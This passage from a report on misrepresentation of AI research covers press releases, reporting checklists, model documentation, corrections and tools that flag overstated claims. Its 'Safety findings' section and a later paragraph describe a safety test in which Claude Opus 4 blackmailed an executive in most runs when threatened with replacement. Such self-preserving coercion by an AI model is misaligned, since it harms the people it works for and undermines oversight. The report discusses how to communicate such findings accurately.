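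Journalists have to produce more stories in less time, so they are tempted to rely on whatever a company or university sends them. Nielsen cites a 2018 study of British news in which nearly 60% of articles about AI were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Those figures predate ChatGPT, and the balance may have changed since.

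Vendors have the most direct incentive to misrepresent research, since a higher score can sell more subscriptions and most customers can't easily check it. AI laboratories also benefit when their models look impressive, as OpenAI briefly did after the post about Erdős problems. They have reasons to play down their mistakes too. In its short explanation on X of the blackmail results, Anthropic left out its own part in them.

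Advocates want a particular law or policy, which for Andreessen Horowitz was light regulation of open models. Critics of AI have incentives too. *If Anyone Builds It* is more persuasive if readers believe that researchers understand almost nothing about how AI works. The oncology experts complained about "negative hype" as well as promises of miracle cures.

An incentive is a reason to check a claim carefully, but it is weak evidence that the claim is false. The 95% report recommended the kind of AI agents its writers worked on, but its confused figures could just as easily have come from haste.

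### Fraud, carelessness and motivated reading

These errors ranged from fraud to carelessness. Whoever set up the fake life2vec calculators committed fraud, since they knew they did not have the model. Workado may only have been careless, as John Carmack was when he signed the letter to President Biden without proofreading it.

In other cases, the original wording encouraged the mistake. Examples are the title *Your Brain on ChatGPT* and the 95% report, which describes its 5% in different ways.

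METR, by contrast, had explained the limits of both its studies. Many people who misused the results engaged in motivated reading, interpreting evidence to fit what they already believed or wanted. In the Erdős episode, the original post was ambiguous and careless, and some of its critics also engaged in motivated reading.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether someone was careless or dishonest, and the answer can change over time. Whoever wrote that researchers had resolved the black box problem may have believed it at the time, but that does not explain why Martin Casado kept the letter on display after admitting the mistake.

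## What researchers, laboratories and others can do

Vague wording and carelessness caused many of the errors described in this report, and researchers, press officers and companies can often prevent such errors with a sentence or two. No reporting rule would have stopped the people behind the fake life2vec calculators, however. Few of the possible remedies have good evidence behind them, and most of that evidence comes from health and social science, so the remedies' effect on AI news is partly a guess.

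### Naming the model and its settings

VERSIO-AI, the checklist that Gringras and Salahshoor propose for papers that test language models, has 13 items:

1. the exact model version, as the provider names it
2. the provider, and how the researchers got access to the model
3. the dates of the tests
4. the model's tier within its family (such as "mini"), and why the researchers chose it
5. what the model stands for in the paper: the best AI available, AI in ordinary use, or one tier only
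6. what the researchers compared it with
7. whether its reasoning mode was on, if it has one
8. how much reasoning the settings allowed
9. tools, such as web search
10. any software that let the model work in several steps or as an agent
11. the style of the prompts
12. settings that affect randomness, and the number of runs per question
13. whether the conclusions match the evidence, with suitable caveats.

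Gringras and Salahshoor consider items 1, 5 and 7 essential, and want journals to reject a paper without review if these are missing. A paper could cover all three in about two sentences. Under item 5, the least obvious of the three, a team that tested gpt-5.4-mini, a small model, could present its results as evidence about AI in ordinary use, but not about frontier models.

Their more detailed specification has a different rule, requiring both the model version and the test date, and they have not yet reconciled the two rules. The date belongs on the short list because readers can infer from a version name the earliest the test could have happened, but not whether a much better model had come out by the time the researchers ran it.

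Nobody knows yet whether the checklist will change anything. Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in 2028, but they point out that an improvement would not prove that the checklist caused it. Researchers also have other checklists to complete, including TRIPOD-LLM, a medical guideline with 19 main items and 50 sub-items, and *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (2026). People who face several overlapping ones may complete them mechanically, so a rule requiring two sentences seems more promising than one requiring 13 items.

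It costs nothing to disclose that a study used an old model, but testing a current one can be expensive. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that research funders pay for access. They warn that otherwise independent academics may have to use free versions, while a few rich groups with close ties to industry do most of the testing of frontier models.

### Putting the limits in the abstract

These details help most in the title and abstract, because many people can't read the rest of the paper, including the methods section. Gringras and Salahshoor could try to extract details from the full text of only about a quarter of the papers in their study (4,766 of 18,574), mostly because of paywalls and licensing.

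The wording of an abstract affects what people believe. Calvin Isch, Timothy Dörr and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania ran an experiment with 1,105 readers, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026). Readers often took causal wording in abstracts as evidence of a cause, even though the studies measured people at a single point in time, a design that usually cannot show what causes what. They made this mistake less often if a label identified the type of study or if the abstract described only an association, and the two changes had similar effects.

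An AI paper could carry a similar label, such as "one model, no web search, tested March 2026". The Pennsylvania experiment did not cover labels like this, but they would take up little space.

Researchers can also list what their results do not show, as METR did for its study of programmers. Anyone who doubted a headline about the study could quickly check it against the list, although the list did not prevent misleading headlines.

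### On the day of publication

Most reporters who cover a paper do so within a few days, so explanations need to be ready when it comes out. The life2vec researchers had a clear FAQ online within a week, but the "death calculator" headlines were already circulating. Before publication, a team could write down the worst headline it can imagine and answer it in an FAQ, which might take a day. Nobody seems to have measured how much this helps, and the MIT researchers' FAQ did not stop people from claiming that ChatGPT damages the brain.

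The full text should be available on the same day. Few people could check the chart behind the 95% figure because the report was hard to obtain.

For press releases, there is better evidence. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran a randomised trial with nine British press offices, which sent them 312 draft releases about health research. They randomly assigned each draft to receive one of the following:

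- suggested wording that matched the headline and main claim to the type of study
- a suggested statement about whether the study could show cause and effect
- both suggestions
- only a harmless synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage".

A press release about an experiment could say that wine "increases" cancer risk. If the study had found only a correlation, the suggested wording was that wine "may increase" the risk or "is associated with" it. Press officers were free to reject the suggestions. The researchers then examined 2,257 news stories about the studies, and compared them both by the random groups and by what the final releases actually contained:

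| Share of news stories with | Change suggested | Change not suggested | Present in release | Absent from release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A headline that matched the evidence | 56% | 52% | 60% | 32% |
| A main claim that matched the evidence | 62% | 60% | 67% | 39% |
| A statement about cause and effect | 15% | 10% | 20% | under 1% |

In the random comparison (the first two columns of figures), only the difference in headlines was statistically significant, and it was small. One reason is that the releases hardly differed between groups. Press officers accepted 41% of the suggested headline changes, and many had written cautiously without prompting. In the groups that received wording suggestions, 91% of the final releases had a suitable main claim, compared with 82% in the other groups.

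The differences in the last two columns are much larger, but they are correlational. Press officers who write carefully may work on different kinds of studies or deal with more careful reporters. Adams and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that journalists do read the releases, so an effect is plausible.

Careful wording did not seem to reduce news coverage much. News outlets covered 55% of the studies whether or not the researchers had suggested claims that better matched the evidence. For statements about cause, the figures were 53% with a suggestion and 56% without, a difference that could easily be chance. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, an earlier observational study of journals' press releases, also found no sign that caveats deterred reporters. A small loss of coverage is still possible, but a press officer who exaggerates to get into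 the news probably gains little.

Better press releases would fix only part of the problem. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that the share of releases with causal overstatements fell from 28% to 13%. Its rough calculation is that the share of overstated news would have fallen only from about 30% to 22% over the same period, even if the releases fully explained the difference between careful and careless stories, because reporters also exaggerate on their own.

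The same study estimated that 40% of the journal articles based on correlations already made causal claims. A press officer who copies such an article will repeat its mistake, so a press release needs to match what the researchers did, even if the article claims more.

### Talking to reporters

Researchers have less control over interviews than over press releases. Wilson advises them to explain what words such as "reason" mean in their work, and to describe the test behind any claim that a model can reason. If a reporter says that a chatbot "understands" something, Wilson suggests acknowledging that this is a natural way to talk, then explaining what the system can't do.

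Researchers can keep expectations realistic by mentioning older successes, such as spam filters and programs that read printed text, which show how long research takes to become a useful product. When a reporter asks about an unethical experiment, researchers should say what the team ought to have done differently, or why nobody should have attempted it. This advice seems sensible, but Wilson presents it as reflection and has not tested it.

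Wilson's paper also puts an asterisk beside every source not known to have passed peer review, including the MIT essay study, and others could do the same. The asterisk doesn't guarantee cautious wording, though. Wilson writes that AI-assisted writing "has been claimed" to produce cognitive debt, but a few sentences later calls everything on the same list "harms".

### Documentation, licences and access

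A model needs its own documentation because a company may use it without reading the paper. A good model card states what the model is for, what data it was trained on and how it performs on other data. The Norwegian students' card gave only their detector's score on abstracts. They could have added its much weaker results on non-academic text in one more row. Workado might have ignored that row, but a customer or reporter who looked up the model would have seen the problem.

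A licence can set conditions on a model's use. For example, the developers of a text detector could forbid schools from punishing students based on its result alone, or require anyone who advertises its score to say what kind of text it was tested on. The second condition would address misrepresentation more directly, since a company can use a model for a permitted purpose and still make false claims about it. But someone has to enforce the licence, and if the developers are two students, they are unlikely to sue a company on another continent.

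Developers can instead keep a model on their own computers and let approved users send it questions. They can then refuse a request, watch for misuse or withdraw access. Restricting access makes it harder for outsiders to check the model, and it doesn't stop others from using the model's name, as the life2vec researchers discovered.

Once a model's weights are public, its developers can still correct or improve the model card, but they can't recall copies of the model or change the products built on it. They therefore have to decide on access before release.

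### Safety findings

A report of a safety experiment should give the conditions before the percentage. Anthropic could have summarised its blackmail results like this: "In an invented scenario with few alternatives, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an executive in 96% of runs. It never did so when nothing threatened the model or its goals." This summary includes the test conditions and the control, and is still alarming enough to interest a reporter. Anthropic could also have added that, as of June 2025, it knew of no such case in real use.

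Anthropic published all of this information, but people had to read past the most dramatic numbers to find it. In the press-release trial, when a release made a suitable main claim, 67% of news stories did too, but only 20% repeated a separate statement about cause and effect. This suggests that reporters are much more likely to keep a condition if it is part of the main claim than if it comes in a later paragraph.

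The denominator belongs there too. "At least one side reached tactical nuclear use in 95% of games" is clearer than "AI chose nuclear weapons 95% of the time", which suggests that the models launched a strike on nearly every move.

Results also need updating when models change. A developer can add a dated note at the top of the original report with the newer models' scores, and say whether it trained those models on similar scenarios. Without that detail, a perfect score may look more reassuring than it is. This is tedious, but the developer usually has the information already.

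### Capability claims by laboratories

A laboratory that announces a breakthrough should name the closest earlier work and let outsiders examine the result first. OpenAI did both badly with the ten Erdős problems. It did much better with the unit distance conjecture, when it published outside mathematicians' comments alongside the proof.

Outside checks take time and may reveal things a company wants to hide from competitors. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's assessment of the company's research to protect such information, but METR disclosed the removal, which at least helped readers judge how far to trust the published version. A check is also more useful if the outsiders choose the test, but Workado can still choose its own under its settlement with the FTC.

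Companies seem to be disclosing less. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index has fallen from 58 to 40, according to the 2026 edition of Stanford University's annual AI Index, which Gringras and Salahshoor cite. This makes outside checks more important, because readers have less information to help them judge a company's claims.

### Correcting the record

People who make a mistake should correct it where they made it. Kevin Weil deleted his post, which stopped it from spreading further under his name but left screenshots with no explanation. Martin Casado's admission on X about the black box claim would have been more useful as a short letter to the House of Lords committee, published beside the firm's evidence.

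Journals can attach a correction to a paper, and newsrooms can fix an article and note what they changed. Fortune's story about the 95% figure still contained errors ten months after publication. Official bodies should correct their own statements too. The FTC, for example, could have amended its press release about Workado.

A correction should also give the right figures, which Workado's email to its subscribers was not required to include. METR set a better example when it explained an error in its time horizon estimates and published new ones.

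### Using AI to find overstated claims

AI can check more papers for overstatement than people could read. Isch, Dörr and colleagues used language models to examine 194,631 social science articles based on measurements at a single point in time. The share with causal language in the title or abstract rose from 20% in 2000 to 60% in 2024.

AI models often make correlations sound more causal when users ask them to simplify research or explain its practical implications, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse*, published in October 2026. Some other prompts produced summaries with fewer causal overstatements than the abstracts themselves.

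The prompt evidently matters. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, which Stuff (2025) also describes, most models dropped qualifiers even when asked to be accurate. The Pennsylvania team had more success asking for caution. The studies used different models and measured different errors, but "don't turn a correlation into a cause" is probably a more useful instruction than "be accurate", because it specifies the error to avoid.

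A user's opinions can also affect the summary. *Narrative License*, a page by the same Pennsylvania group, the Computational Social Science Lab, warns that models may describe one paper differently to people with different beliefs. A reader who asks "How does this prove that AI is overhyped?" may get a less careful answer than one who asks what the researchers measured.

Other tools compare a claim directly with its evidence. One is RIGOURATE, which James and colleagues trained on machine learning papers. It finds the evidence for each claim in a paper's abstract and introduction, then scores the claim from 0 (well supported) to 1 (clearly overstated). In a demonstration, they reworded a claim but kept the evidence the same. A version beginning "We formally prove" scored 0.85, because the paper contained experiments but no proof. A version beginning "Our observations suggest", which also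 claimed less, scored 0.1.

The scores used to train RIGOURATE came from other AI models. They agreed fairly well with the ratings of two human experts, but the comparison covered only 30 claims, and RIGOURATE reproduced those scores only moderately well. James and colleagues say that a high score should prompt a person to look more closely, not lead to automatic rejection. Authors could use such a tool before submitting a paper, when a false alarm wastes only a few minutes. It would not help if the evidence in the paper was wrong.

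News articles are harder to check. Cao, Jamalipour Soofi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Misinformation in Scientific News Reporting?*, tested several models on 2,400 articles, half reliable and half unreliable. People had written half of them and AI the rest. In the best overall result, GPT-4 summarised each article and compared the summary with related research abstracts:

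| | Written by people | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 71% |
| Reliable articles judged reliable | 79% | 98% |
| Unreliable articles caught (calculated from the rows above) | about 81% | about 44% |

GPT-4 therefore missed more than half of the false articles written by AI. Most of the unreliable articles written by people came from known fake news sites. Separating articles from such sites from those of reputable outlets is much easier than noticing that a Fortune story counted companies that never ran a pilot. Today's models would probably do better, but they would need to be tested on that harder task.

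The Stevens Institute of Technology press release *Stevens Team Teaches AI Models to Spot Misleading Scientific Reporting* (2025) gives an accuracy of about 75% and suggests the work could lead to a browser plug-in. Suppose the plug-in checked 1,000 articles written by people, of which 50 were unreliable. At GPT-4's error rates, it would catch about 40 of the unreliable articles and wrongly flag about 200 reliable ones, so only about one warning in six would be correct.

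The press release also describes the articles as "news reports on scientific breakthroughs" without mentioning that they were all about COVID-19. This overgeneralises the university's own result, the same kind of error its tool is meant to detect in science news.

### Objections to more caution

Adams and colleagues cite an experiment in which caveats made readers see the researchers as less confident without making the story less interesting. Readers may still ignore caveats, and the trial suggests that most news stories leave them out. Writers should focus on the difference between phrases such as "might", "could" and "linked to" and a direct statement of cause, because finer distinctions are probably wasted. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* cites earlier work in which readers noticed that difference but did not consistently treat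 any one of the three phrases as stronger than the others.

Too much caution can also mislead. If a well-run experiment shows that a threat of replacement makes a model more likely to blackmail someone in a test, the researchers should say so plainly, even if they don't know how often it would happen elsewhere. Adding "may" to every sentence hides which claims are well supported and could make a real danger or ability sound doubtful. Adams and colleagues avoided this by recommending strong wording for experiments and cautious wording for correlations.

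A more serious worry is that researchers who fear headlines or criticism will publish less. Gringras and Salahshoor tried to reduce that fear by naming six papers with good reporting and none with bad reporting. This is kind to researchers, but others can't learn as easily from the faults. Their free online tool partly makes up for this by letting anyone enter a paper's identifier and see how far the tested model was behind the frontier.

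Keeping a model private is sometimes reasonable, especially if it could reveal personal data. It is much harder to justify keeping a safety result private because journalists might exaggerate it. Other developers may have the same problem in their models, and they can't look for it if they don't know about it.

### Rewriting a headline

Gringras and Salahshoor's hypothetical study of clinical diagnosis is a good example to correct, because its abstract and headline are both short and wrong. Suppose the study's researchers gave GPT-4o mini 100 written cases in March 2026 and it diagnosed 41 correctly. The date and scores are invented for this example.

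| | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis. | GPT-4o mini, without reasoning, tools or web search, correctly diagnosed 41 of 100 written cases in March 2026. |
| Headline | AI fails at clinical diagnosis | Small AI model misdiagnoses most cases in test |

The new abstract sentence gives the model, the main settings and the date in 18 words, and it replaces "fail" with a score. Whether 41 out of 100 is a failure depends on how well doctors do on the same cases. If they averaged 38, the original sentence would also have been misleading because the model outscored them. The words "written cases" also matter, because a doctor with a real patient can ask questions and order tests.

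The headline has less room, but it can include the words "small" and "in test". A hospital that reads "small" can see that the result may not apply to the product it is considering, and "in test" shows that nobody misdiagnosed a patient. The first paragraph of the story can give the model's name, the date and the settings, and say that the researchers did not test a stronger model.

Adding a hedge would not have corrected the original, because "AI may fail at clinical diagnosis" is still a claim about AI in general, and the researchers tested one small model.

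Accurate sentences are not always longer than exaggerated ones. The Computational Social Science Lab gives two invented examples about social media. The accurate one, at 17 words, says that heavier users in a sample of 80 undergraduates reported slightly higher anxiety. The exaggerated one, at 18 words, says that social media causes anxiety and explains the rise in young people's mental health disorders.
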